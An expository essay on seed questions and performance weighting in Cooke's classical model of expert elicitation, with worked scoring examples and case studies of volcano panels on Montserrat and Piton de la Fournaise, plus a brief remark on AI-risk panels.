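# Seed Questions in Expert Elicitations on Volcanoes, Ice Sheets and Emerging Pathogens, and What They Suggest for AI

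## Seed questions and how they become weights

Structured expert elicitation is a way of turning specialists' judgment into probabilities by a procedure that the analysts write down in advance. People resort to it when a decision hangs on a quantity that nobody has measured and nobody can measure in time, such as the chance that a quiet volcano will erupt within ten years, or the rise in sea level that a failing ice sheet would cause by 2100. The analysts put precisely worded questions to a panel, record each answer as a probability distribution, and combine the distributions into one. That combined distribution is the *pooled expert*, because the analysts can treat it as the answer of one extra panel member. (Much of the literature uses the term "decision maker" for it, though it decides nothing.)

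Procedures differ most over how to combine the answers. *Equal weighting* gives every expert the same influence. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed an alternative, the *classical model*, in publications that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) date to 1987–1991. In this model, analysts also ask *seed questions*, whose true answers they already know or will know soon. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the questions that nobody can check. Much of the early practice was in nuclear safety, and the method reached volcanology in the 1990s, when Willy Aspinall used it on the island of Montserrat. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reports 45 panels that had answered seed questions, on subjects from crane failures to SARS.

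Expert panels on the risks of advanced AI face the same difficulty as these panels. The outcomes of most concern have not happened, so there is no track record for rating the experts who estimate their probability.

### What seed questions stand in for

Analysts can hardly ever test an expert's probabilities against the outcomes of the *target questions*, the ones they convened the panel to answer. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, describe targets as the results of experiments that are physically possible but out of scale in money, time, distance or morals. If someone could run the experiment within the life of the study, the analysts would run it instead of asking experts. A single outcome would also be weak evidence, because one eruption cannot show whether the volcanologist who gave it a 10% chance was badly wrong or merely unlucky.

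So the analysts need other questions, and Cooke and Goossens argue in their 2008 review that suitable ones must exist. Expert judgment makes sense only when there are theories and measurements that bear on the problem but the quantity itself is out of reach. Nobody consults a panel about the speed of light, since physicists have measured it and would all give the same figure, or about the inclinations of a god, since no one has the relevant expertise. Toxicologists, for example, do not test lethal doses on people, but they have data on other species. Real expertise therefore rests on measurements, and the analysts can ask about those.

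That argument shows that seed questions can be found, but not that good scores on them predict good answers to the target questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, list this carry-over among the model's main assumptions. Cooke and Goossens report that scores on almanac questions (general knowledge of the kind found in reference books) do not predict scores on questions from an expert's own field. Their 1999 guide describes an experiment with a similar result, in which teachers at a technical training institution beat their students on technical questions, in both accuracy and precision, but did no better on general knowledge. To test whether scores on well-chosen seeds carry over to unseen questions, researchers have since set weights using some seeds and checked them on others. For the targets themselves, analysts can only ask the people who commissioned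 the study whether the seeds seem relevant, and whether an expert whose narrow ranges missed most of the known values should have as much influence as one whose ranges caught them.

If the answer is yes, or if no relevant seeds can be found, Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to choose a more modest goal. Analysts can still survey the range of opinion in a field or give each group of stakeholders equal representation. But they cannot claim what Cooke and Goossens call rational consensus, in which all parties commit to a scientific method of combining the experts' judgments before anyone knows the result.

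Where relevant seeds exist, the analysts use them to score each expert, to derive weights from the scores, and to score the pooled expert. Any rule that combines the experts' answers on the targets can also combine their answers on the seeds, so the analysts can score the result against the known values, as they do for each expert.

### Statistical accuracy

For each quantity, seed or target, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who gives 10, 30 and 80 for some quantity thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below 10, an even chance that it lies below 30, and a 5% chance that it lies above 80. The three numbers cut the line into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect assigned the probabilities

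$$p=(0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05).$$

Once the analysts have the true values of the seeds, the *realizations*, they count how many fell in each of that expert's four intervals. Dividing the counts by the number of seeds $N$ gives four observed shares, $s=(s_1,s_2,s_3,s_4)$. If the expert's percentiles mean what they should, $s$ will lie close to $p$. The model measures the gap by

$$2N\,I(s\mid p)=2N\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j},$$

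where $I(s\mid p)$ is the relative information, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of $s$ with respect to $p$. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Suppose the realizations really were independent draws with probabilities $p$. Then, for large $N$, this statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to one). The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the p-value: the probability that someone whose percentiles were exactly right would show a gap at least this large by luck. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

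With sixteen seeds, the expected counts are 0.8, 7.2, 7.2 and 0.8, so an expert whose realizations fell 1, 7, 7, 1 has come as close as whole numbers allow. Here $s=(0.0625, 0.4375, 0.4375, 0.0625)$. The two outer intervals together contribute $0.125\ln 1.25\approx 0.0279$ and the two inner ones $0.875\ln 0.972\approx -0.0247$. Multiplying their sum by 32 gives a statistic of about 0.10, and the p-value is 0.99. For an expert whose counts are 4, 4, 4, 4, half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have held nine in ten. The sum is then $0.5\ln 5+0.5\ln 0.556\approx 0.511$, the statistic is 16.3 and the p-value is about 0.001. The table adds some cases in between and two others.

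| Realizations in the four intervals | Outside the 5–95% range | 2N·I(s\|p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 7, 1 | 2 of 16 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 2, 6, 6, 2 | 4 of 16 | 2.95 | 0.40 |
| 3, 5, 5, 3 | 6 of 16 | 8.57 | 0.036 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 of 16 | 16.3 | 0.001 |
| 0, 8, 8, 0 | 0 of 16 | 3.37 | 0.34 |
| 0, 0, 16, 0 | 0 of 16 | 25.6 | 0.00001 |

With counts of 0, 8, 8, 0, the expert's ranges were probably too wide, but sixteen seeds are too few to establish it, and the accuracy score falls only slightly. With 0, 0, 16, 0, every true value lay between the expert's median and the top of the expert's range, and the score falls close to zero. Cooke and Goossens report a similar case from a panel that the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran on how radioactive particles settle out of the air. The equally weighted pooled expert had an accuracy score of 0.001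 because all but one of the 14 true values lay above its median.

The hypothesis under test also assumes independence, meaning that each realization should fall into its interval regardless of where the others fell. An expert who noticed early misses and widened later ranges would violate this assumption. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that independence is a requirement made on the client's behalf, not a description of how experts think, because the client wants experts who do not need to learn from the exercise. He adds that the model uses the language of significance tests but does not reject any expert, and that it uses the p-value only as a measure of support.

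Hanea and Nane argue that these scores support only coarse comparisons. They construct two experts who give identical ranges on ten seeds and differ only in four medians. The expert whose four medians equal the true values scores 0.39, because the model counts a true value equal to the median as lying below it. The other scores 0.83, the highest score possible with ten seeds. They also show by simulation that the chi-square approximation is poor at ten seeds. They recommend treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and reading little into differences above it.

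This is hard to reconcile with how the scores are used. If weights are proportional to accuracy, the expert with 0.83 gets about twice the influence of the one with 0.39. The method is much better justified when it separates experts with tolerable scores from the many with very poor ones. Of 322 experts in the Delft collection of studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

A good score for statistical accuracy shows that an expert's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, but it is not evidence of special insight. In one Dutch study, traders estimated each evening the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange, so the seed and target questions were the same. They scored very well, with a statistical accuracy of 0.95 for the pooled expert, but Cooke and Goossens note that the traders predicted the opening price no better than a simple historical average.

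### The information score

An expert could get a decent accuracy score by giving enormous ranges every time. Such answers would be useless, so the model also scores how concentrated each expert's distributions are. It measures concentration relative to a background distribution, which the analysts choose and apply to every expert. This distribution is usually uniform over a range that covers every expert's percentiles and the realization, with 10% added at each end. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, the analysts make it uniform on a logarithmic scale instead.

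The three percentiles do not fix a whole distribution. The analysts fill in the rest by adding as little as possible: with a uniform background, they spread each interval's probability evenly across that interval. For one question the information score then comes to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{r_j},$$

where $r_j$ is the fraction of the background range that interval $j$ covers. The expert's overall score is the average over the questions. Take a percentage, with 0 to 100 as the range. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 give $r=(0.4,0.1,0.1,0.4)$ and a score of about 1.15. Percentiles of 49, 50 and 51, a range ten times narrower, give about 3.20.

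Ten times the precision has brought less than three times the score, whereas going from two misses to eight in the accuracy table cut the score by a factor of about a thousand. Cooke and Goossens, in their 1999 guide, call accuracy a "fast" function and information a "slow" one. They write that with 20 seeds and five experts, accuracy typically varies over four orders of magnitude, while information seldom varies by more than a factor of three. For the 2018 elicitation on ice sheets, which used sixteen seeds, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* that accuracy scores varied over seven orders of magnitude and information scores again by a factor of three.

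When the model multiplies the two scores, the result therefore depends almost entirely on accuracy. If the careful expert, with counts of 1, 7, 7, 1, has an information score of 1.15, and the overconfident one, with counts of 4, 4, 4, 4, has a score of 3.20, the products are about 1.14 and 0.003. The careful expert's product is some 370 times larger. Cooke and Goossens intend this, because no amount of precision should make up for ranges that miss the true values. Information matters only between experts of similar accuracy, where it favours the one who gives narrower ranges.

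The drawback of this speed is that, by the guide's rule of thumb, removing one seed out of 20 can change an expert's accuracy by a factor of two. According to the guide, the pooled distributions usually move much less, but analysts should always check by leaving out the seeds one at a time and recomputing.

### From scores to weights

Expert $e$ receives the weight

$$w(e)=\mathrm{Cal}(e)\times\mathrm{Inf}(e)\quad\text{if }\mathrm{Cal}(e)\ge\alpha,\qquad w(e)=0\quad\text{otherwise,}$$

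where $\mathrm{Cal}$ is statistical accuracy, $\mathrm{Inf}$ the information score and $\alpha$ a cut-off. This is *performance weighting*. The cut-off may look like a crude addition, but it follows from the requirement that experts should have no reason to misstate their beliefs.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Some plausible rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever then happened. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 60% and announces $q$ has an expected score of $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, which is largest at $q=1$, so they do best by claiming certainty. The classical model's product of scores has a similar weakness. Its information factor has no upper limit, so an expert could try to make up for low accuracy with ever narrower ranges. The cut-off prevents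 this. Roughly, experts who state percentiles other than their real ones must expect their accuracy to fall towards zero as the number of seeds grows, and once it is below $\alpha$ they get zero weight however narrow their ranges are. Cooke proved that the product with a cut-off is strictly proper "asymptotically", that is, for a large number of seeds. With ten or sixteen seeds, the incentive to be honest holds only approximately.

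The theory requires a positive cut-off but does not specify its value, which analysts usually choose using the seed questions. As Bamber and colleagues describe the procedure, the analysts start with every expert included, compute the pooled expert, and record the product of its accuracy and information. They then remove the least accurate expert, reweight the others, score the new pooled expert, and repeat until hardly anyone is left. They keep the version with the highest score. This often eliminates most of the panel. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert ended up with all the weight.

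Clients tend to be alarmed when an expert gets zero weight. Cooke and Goossens suggest replying that zero weight does not mean zero value, because other experts had already contributed what this one knew, and having someone who could stand in for them makes the panel's results more robust. That is a fair reply when the expert fell just below an optimized cut-off. It is less convincing when the expert's ranges missed the true value on half the seed questions, and it seems better then to say that the answers were unreliable.

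Another way to set weights is to skip the scores and search directly for the weights that make the pooled expert perform best. Cooke and Goossens tried this and found that the resulting weights had little to do with how well the individuals had done. In a study of property rents, the best mixture on the seed questions would have left out a portfolio manager with an accuracy of 0.15 and included one with 0.02. Experts would rightly find that haphazard, and the scoring rule prohibits it.

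With the weights in hand, the pooled expert for question $i$ is the weighted average of the experts' probability densities $f_{e,i}$:

$$f_{i}(x)=\frac{\sum_e w(e)\,f_{e,i}(x)}{\sum_e w(e)}.$$

The analysts apply the same formula to seeds and targets. (A variant recomputes the weights for each question from the information score on that question alone, so that experts can lower their own influence where they feel less sure.) The formula averages densities rather than percentiles, and the difference matters. If two equally weighted experts judge a percentage, and one gives 5, 15 and 25 while the other gives 40, 50 and 60, averaging their percentiles yields 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, a narrow range to which each expert gives a probability of only about 13%. Averaging the densities yields roughly 6, 35 and 59, which preserves the disagreement. Cooke and colleagues found that combining percentiles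 increases prediction error, more under equal weighting than under performance weighting.

### What makes a good seed question

Weights can be calculated from any set of questions with known answers, so whether they mean anything depends on the choice of seeds. Practitioners classify seeds in two ways, the first of which is by subject matter. A *domain seed* comes from the same field as the target questions. In a study of Dutch dikes, the targets concerned the ratio of predicted to measured water levels when the water stood more than 3.5 metres above the baseline, and the seeds concerned the same ratio at about 2 metres, where measurements existed. An *adjacent seed* comes from a neighbouring field. Hanea and Nane describe a parasite that had newly appeared in a species of oyster. There were no data on that pairing, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and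 a related parasite in the same species.

Seed questions also differ in whether the answer is already on record. A *prediction seed* asks for a value that nobody has yet measured or published. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. Its seed questions could ask for the share in the years 2015 to 2018, if the only source was a World Health Organization report due that December. A *retrodiction seed* asks for a value that is on record but unknown to the experts, such as the size of past *Salmonella* outbreaks that appear only in confidential reports.

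Hanea and Nane consider domain predictions the most desirable seeds and adjacent retrodictions the last resort. Between them are domain retrodictions and adjacent predictions, which are reasonable and make up most seeds used in practice. Whether a seed is domain or adjacent depends on the target question as much as on the seed itself. A question about outbreaks in Dutch provinces is a domain seed if the panel must forecast outbreaks in those provinces, but arguably only an adjacent one if it must forecast them for the European Union.

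The preference for measurements that will arrive shortly after the session is partly practical, because experts cannot look up or half remember a number that does not exist yet. Hanea and Nane want the facilitator present, at least on a video call, while the expert answers retrodictions, but this is unnecessary for predictions.

When no such measurement is coming, the next choice is past data that the experts have not seen in that form. The 1999 guide by Cooke and Goossens suggests unpublished experiments, and allows questions somewhat outside the study's field as long as an expert can make an educated guess. Hanea and Nane add that a good seed should make the expert combine several sources of uncertainty, as the targets do, rather than test memory. They also want seed and target questions to have the same format, because skill at one kind of judgment may not transfer to another. They cite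 two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

A seed question can be on topic and still be a poor choice. In a study for the European Space Agency, analysts asked specialists in space debris how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, as a check on their forecasts for the next ten years. The specialists didn't know the yearly figures and assumed that the number had grown, but it had varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens consider the choice of seed questions unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge.

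The recommended number of seed questions has gradually risen. Cooke's 1991 book recommended 8 to 10, the 1999 guide gives 10 to 30 as typical, and Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 in a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. They present this as a guideline from experience, not a result of research on how experts tire.

### Methods that use no seeds

Many elicitations do not use seed questions. Equal weighting is the simplest method, and the 1999 guide accepts it when nothing better is available, but warns that the pooled distribution can become very diffuse as the panel grows. In the Delphi method, experts answer rounds of questionnaires, seeing a summary of the group's answers and revising their own if they wish, without other contact. The original version collected single estimates with no indication of uncertainty, but Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024),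 in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe a later version that collects distributions. In the Sheffield framework, experts first answer alone and then discuss their differences with a trained facilitator, who asks them to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from the discussion. The IDEA protocol consists of individual estimates, a discussion, a second round of individual estimates and, optionally, weights from seed questions. It is less clear which of these methods works best than their advocates suggest. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to compare the classical model, the Sheffield framework and IDEA properly.

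## Scored volcano panels on Montserrat, 1995 to 2011

The classical model came to volcanology because of a dispute among scientists in 1976, when La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began producing swarms of earthquakes and bursts of steam. As Sparks and Aspinall recount in *Volcanic Activity* (2004), one group, led by Haroun Tazieff, judged that no major eruption was coming. Others thought one might be, with more than 70,000 people in danger, and advised an evacuation. The authorities remembered the 1902 eruption on nearby Martinique, which had killed as many as 29,000 people, and followed the advice to evacuate. The evacuation lasted three months and cost several hundred million dollars, and no magma erupted.

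Tazieff could claim to have been right, though Sparks and Aspinall think the cautious scientists understood the uncertainties better. The scientists had argued in public with each other and with journalists and politicians. According to Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, their whole field lost credibility as a result.

At a symposium in Rome in 1993, Aspinall and Gordon Woo, a specialist in the mathematics of natural catastrophes, proposed that volcanologists in a crisis should use the classical model to give their opinions. In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a small British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting for the first time in some 400 years. The eruption destroyed the main town, Plymouth, and the population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. Wadge, Voight and colleagues, in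 *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, count five phases in which lava came out between November 1995 and February 2010. Aspinall's procedure was in use from the first weeks, and it was the first of its kind in a volcanic emergency. Tadini and colleagues (2022), in *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano*, call it the classic example of successful elicitation in a volcanic crisis.

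### Seeds written in the first weeks

Aspinall describes the seeds as a small set that the team put together in a hurry. One asked what percentage of deaths from volcanoes worldwide had been due to pyroclastic flows, the fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that were also the main danger on Montserrat. Another asked for the approximate published cost of a well-known evacuation. He does not say how many questions there were or who wrote them. For the history of the procedure, he refers readers to a 1998 conference paper he wrote with Cooke. Years later, in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall (2013) still listed as unresolved whether the facilitator, the owner of the problem or both should choose the seeds.

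Neither example concerns Soufrière Hills or volcanoes like it, which build a dome of stiff lava over the vent until part of the dome collapses. Both answers were already on record. If the other questions were similar, the panel relied on adjacent retrodictions, the type of seed question that Hanea and Nane consider a last resort.

Aspinall defends the choice by arguing that the questions should test how people reason about volcanic hazards, not their scholarship. The argument has some force, because few volcanologists know what share of deaths pyroclastic flows have caused. To answer, they must recall the worst eruptions, allow for the ones they have forgotten and decide how wide a range to give. Forecasting an eruption takes some of the same skills. The questions also suited a mixed team, since technicians and junior scientists answered them alongside visiting professors. Aspinall notes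 that a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored the junior staff's views, though some of them were more directly involved with the eruption than the visitors. And in 1995 the volcano had no recent eruptions on which to base seed questions.

This last reason soon stopped applying. Within months the observatory was measuring the volcano intensively, and the analysts could have asked each expert to predict, for example, the volume of the dome in four weeks' time. Domain predictions like this are the best type of seed. Aspinall does not describe any such rescoring. More than seventy scientists and technical staff worked at the observatory in its first ten years, and nearly all of them answered the seed set from the first weeks. He does not give the number of elicitations. Keeping the same set made the scores of newcomers and veterans comparable, but newcomers could have heard the answers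 from colleagues, and an expert's 1995 score may have been out of date after years of watching the volcano.

### Softened weights

At the standard setting, the highest weight in the Montserrat group was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall then reduced what he calls the power of the calibration test, which means multiplying the statistic behind the accuracy score by a fraction, as if the expert had answered fewer seeds. This makes the test less able to tell good experts from bad ones. The overconfident expert with counts of 4, 4, 4, 4 on sixteen seeds, whose accuracy was about 0.001, would score about 0.14 at a power of one third, and a nearly perfect expert's lead over this one would shrink from about a thousandfold to about sevenfold. For the Montserrat group, a power of one half cut the ratio of highest to lowest weight to 174, and a power of 0.33 cut it to 27.

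In *Performance-based expert judgement*, slides for a workshop on earthquake hazard, Aspinall (2005) writes that the volcano work typically used a low power to limit the range of weights. In his 2006 chapter, he explains that stakeholders find a narrower range of weights easier to tolerate and that the pooled expert then covers more of the real spread of opinion. As the power fell, the pooled expert's accuracy on the seeds hardly changed, but its ranges widened because experts with low scores counted for more.

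So the Montserrat panels tested a milder form of performance weighting, though 27 to 1 is still far from equal weighting. It isn't clear how much the weights changed the forecasts. For a British study of dam safety, Aspinall compared the usual optimized weights with a version that kept at least six of the eleven experts in the pool, and found mostly modest differences. He reports no such comparison for the Montserrat forecasts.

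### Target questions and what the panel did with the answers

The panel's targets were the probabilities of named events. For the first elicitations, in August and September 1995, the analysts arranged the events in an *event tree*, a diagram in which each branching point lists what could happen next and each branch carries a probability. The early tree covered the next six months and included, for example, whether magma would reach the surface, whether a dome or an explosion would come first, and whether pyroclastic flows would stay in one valley or also run to the north or west. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it. With invented numbers, if there is an 80% chance that the dome keeps growing, a 30% chance that a growing dome has a large collapse and a 10% chance that such a collapse sends flows towards houses, the path has a probability of 2.4%.

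From 1997 a panel appointed by the British government met about every six months, and it became the Scientific Advisory Committee in 2003. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, report that it usually estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios over the next year. The members discussed the latest monitoring data, computer models and similar volcanoes elsewhere, then gave a range for each probability. In a typical question from Aspinall's 2013 slides, they estimated the probability that, given current conditions, the first significant development within the next year would be a resumption of lava extrusion. The committee's weighted answer was 34.1%, with a credible range from 6.3% to 66.1%. The slides don't date the forecast, so readers cannot compare it with the eruption's later course.

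These probabilities then went into a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs through the coming year many thousands of times. Each run draws values for the uncertain quantities, including the elicited ones, from their distributions to determine which events happen, which areas they affect and how many people die. Plotting the share of runs with at least $N$ deaths against $N$ gives a curve of the risk to the population. The same method gives the yearly chance of death for someone living in a particular zone.

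The first full assessment came after pyroclastic flows killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone in June 1997, on the eruption's worst day. After a scientific meeting in Antigua that December, Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, estimated the probabilities of deaths under several scenarios, using population figures from November 1997. Later assessments compared policies. One from September 2001 showed how much the risk would fall if the authorities moved the boundary of the exclusion zone further from the volcano, alongside the risks from hurricanes and earthquakes.

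Much of the final risk figure came from measurements and physical models rather than expert judgment. Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge (2009), in *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat*, explain that the panel used these where it could and elicited values where understanding was more qualitative. For pyroclastic flows, the experts judged how often they would happen, and computer models estimated how far they would run. In January 2007 a collapse sent flows towards inhabited areas, and within weeks the committee and its colleagues had four such models running instead of one. According to Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Modelling risk and risking models*, the calculated risk rose because of the new models, not because of any change in the volcano. Better weights on the experts would not have affected that increase.

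### Ranges that no outcome can test

Experts gave a low, a middle and a high value for both seed and target questions. On a seed question, the range is for a number that exists, such as a percentage of deaths, so the analysts can see whether the number falls inside it. On a target question, the range is for a probability, but the outcome at the end of the year is 1 if lava has come out and 0 if it hasn't. Both lie outside the range from 6.3% to 66.1%, as they would lie outside almost any range an uncertain expert might give.

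In his chapter, Aspinall distinguishes the probability of a single event from the frequency of an event in a large class of similar cases, which observers can at least approximate, and warns that careless wording confuses the two. The Montserrat questions were about one volcano in one year. If they had asked what share of dome-building volcanoes in this condition resume extrusion within a year, there would have been a true value for an expert's range to contain, and the seed questions would have tested nearly the right skill.

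Volcanologists often find such questions hard. *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment* (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2017) reports a 2011 survey of scientists at volcano observatories around the world about the chance of a major eruption at their own volcano. The survey asked for the chance within 3, 30 and 300 years, and for the number of years within which an eruption was certain or had at least an even chance. Of 70 respondents, 71% contradicted themselves somewhere. Eighteen gave a longer period for an even chance than for certainty. Thirty-one gave a low probability for the next 300 years but a much shorter period within which they were certain of an eruption. Respondents' confidence was mostly unrelated to their consistency.

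A volcanologist could give a sensible range for the cost of an evacuation and still make mistakes like these, so the Montserrat seeds would not have caught them. The survey does exaggerate the problem for a real panel, because it was informal, nothing depended on the answers, and no facilitator was there to point out contradictions. Donovan and colleagues suggest training. Another remedy would be to score experts on the events themselves.

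### The forecasts against the volcano

Aspinall and Wadge did this for the panel as a whole, which was possible because these targets resolved within about a year. They tested 110 scenario probabilities against what happened, using the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. For a single forecast it is $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The skill score compares this with the score $B_0$ of some baseline forecast:

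$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{(f-o)^2}{B_0}.$$

The score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline and negative for a worse one. Aspinall's slides give the counts for all forecasts and for those he classes as life-critical. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the last row of the table.

| Forecasts | Number | Better than baseline | Equal or worse | Share better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
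| All | 110 | 84 | 26 | 76% |
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 | 14 | 81% |
| Other | 35 | 23 | 12 | 66% |

Both the slides and the 2015 chapter give 83% for the life-critical forecasts, but 61 of 75 is 81%. Aspinall and Wadge conclude that the experts outperformed an "uninformed" forecast in the overwhelming majority of cases. They add that no event had surprised the scientists or exceeded the scenarios in size or intensity, and that the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

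The strength of this record depends on the baseline, and neither account gives the baseline probabilities. If the panel says 34.1% and the event does not happen, the forecast's Brier score is 0.116. Against a baseline of 50%, which scores 0.25, its skill is 0.54. Against a baseline of 20%, which scores 0.04, its skill is about −1.9. If the baseline was 50%, any forecast on the right side of even odds counts as a success, which is easy when most of the events are rare. The count also shows how often the panel beat the baseline but not by how much. The 110 cases aren't independent either, since a committee that meets every six months and looks a year ahead often forecasts the same months twice.

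Aspinall notes that the 14 life-critical failures include some important life-threatening scenarios, and reads the failures as a sign of caution. Caution is understandable in people advising on evacuations, but a probability that overstates a danger is still wrong, and caution had harmed the people of Guadeloupe in 1976.

The record contains even less evidence about seed questions. Aspinall and Wadge scored only the forecasts of the panel as a whole. To find out whether the weights helped, someone would have to score an equally weighted pool on the same 110 events. It would be even more useful to check whether the people who scored well on the seed questions later gave better probabilities for the volcano. Hardly any other elicitation has had target questions that could test this directly. Aspinall lists an auditable record among the method's strengths, so the individual answers should exist,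 but neither account reports such a comparison.

### Objections and replies

Aspinall raises the most relevant objection, conceding that scoring experts is harder to justify for volcanic hazard than in a more precisely defined field such as meteorology. He answers that the analysts can constrain the weights until the result is acceptable to the stakeholders. Constraining the weights limits the harm a poorly chosen seed question can do, but it does not make the question more relevant.

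Aspinall reports that some volcanologists were reluctant to adopt unfamiliar methods in the middle of an emergency, and that many scientists did not know about subjective probability. About a fifth of the scientists in the 2011 survey would not give numerical chances, some of them because they considered the uncertainty too great. Aspinall argues that having no procedure is worse, because self-promoting individuals can then dominate the advice, as he says they have in other eruptions. When people answer semi-confidentially, they can say what they believe about a matter of life and death without having to defend it before colleagues, politicians or the press.

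Social scientists questioned whether the procedure kept science and politics as separate as it seemed to. Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo (2012), in *The use of belief-based probabilistic methods in volcanology*, combined a study of elicitation on Montserrat with a survey of volcanologists worldwide. For their later article, Donovan and Oppenheimer drew on 62 interviews with residents, scientists and officials, and on fieldwork at the observatory in 2008 and 2009. They argue that probabilities and hazard maps have a political role, because the authorities use them to justify zone boundaries and the scientists know it. Where the committee drew the line between two zones changed the calculated risk in each. One resident complained that one house had to be evacuated while the house next door did not. During an evacuation in 2002 and 2003, a group of residents had taken the governor to court.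 Yet a British official praised the committee for producing "hard numbers" uninformed by human geography.

According to Aspinall and Wadge, the committee published its full technical reports as well as short summaries, and it left decisions to the authorities. Few if any changes to the zones can be traced to a specific piece of its advice, though most were consistent with the risks it had estimated. Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that the authorities gave the committee no formal account of the reasons for their decisions.

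Donovan and Oppenheimer do not discuss the seed questions, but their criticism is relevant to them. Scores can only rank the people on the panel, and no social scientist had an official part in the risk assessments. It is therefore a little odd that one of the two recorded seed questions was about the cost of an evacuation.

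## Seed questions in later volcano panels, 2005 to 2025

For most of the volcanoes that later panels studied, the experts had less evidence than there was for Montserrat. Vesuvius last erupted in 1944, and Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic basin on the western edge of Naples, last erupted in 1538. In 2008 Augusto Neri and colleagues published an event tree for Vesuvius with probabilities from scored experts, and in 2015 a group led by Andrea Bevilacqua used scored experts to map where a new vent might open at Campi Flegrei. *Structured Expert Judgement in Volcanology* (2022), a seminar paper given in Delft, describes panels on volcanoes in Italy and Ecuador that had different aims but all used the classical model.

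When a volcano has had no recent eruption of the type being studied, analysts can draw seed questions from its more ordinary past activity, from other volcanoes or from the scientific literature. A 2021 panel on Piton de la Fournaise relied mainly on that volcano's own past, while a 2023 panel on the Greek volcano Kolumbo relied mainly on other volcanoes.

### Piton de la Fournaise: seeds from the volcano's own record

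Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of La Réunion in the Indian Ocean, has erupted about twice a year since 1935, almost always inside an uninhabited caldera. Between 1979, when the island's observatory opened, and April 2021, 81 eruptions occurred inside the caldera and two outside it, where people live. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (Tadini, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise about an eruption outside the caldera.

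The exercise used an invented lava eruption just above La Plaine des Palmistes, a municipality of about 6,000 people. On 13 April 2021, 28 experts from nine countries took part by video call. They included university researchers, observatory staff, doctoral students, civil protection officers and a retired journalist who had covered the volcano for more than 30 years. The experts received four bulletins in the observatory's usual format, which followed the crisis from the first earthquakes to a day-old lava flow. After each bulletin they had 20 minutes to answer three target questions, such as when the lava would cut through the town.

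Before the first bulletin, the experts had 45 minutes to answer 16 seed questions. Fourteen were about the island's topography and population and the volcano's past lava eruptions, and two were about lava eruptions and remote sensing in general. The day before, the experts had heard presentations on the volcano that covered 32 eruptions from 1998 to 2007 in detail. Tadini and colleagues write that the presentations did not contain the answers, "at least not directly", so the experts still had to reason and allow for uncertainty. Even so, the fourteen local questions probably favoured people who had listened well. The experts also worked at their own desks, and the analysts could only ask them not to search the web.

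These fourteen seeds look like domain seeds because they concern the same volcano as the targets, but the target eruption was unlike the ones on record. Magma would rise directly from a deep source and bypass the system under the summit, and Tadini and colleagues conclude that data from past eruptions might not be fully comparable. They also suspect that 81 typical eruptions had shaped the local experts' thinking. After the first two bulletins, one expert asked whether the earthquake map was wrong, because the source lay beyond its edge. Seeds about slopes remain relevant wherever the lava comes out, but seeds about past eruptions could favor experts who know the usual pattern, which the scenario was meant to break.

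The analysts dropped one of the two general questions after seeing the answers, which were widely scattered and had far larger uncertainties than those for any other seed. Tadini and colleagues suggest that the question concerned an extreme case too remote from Piton de la Fournaise. They say it is normal to exclude a few seeds that are grossly ambiguous or fail to separate good experts from bad ones, and cite the Campi Flegrei panel as a precedent. Neither reason clearly applies here. The panel had to judge an unfamiliar, extreme case, and a question that many experts get wrong is informative.

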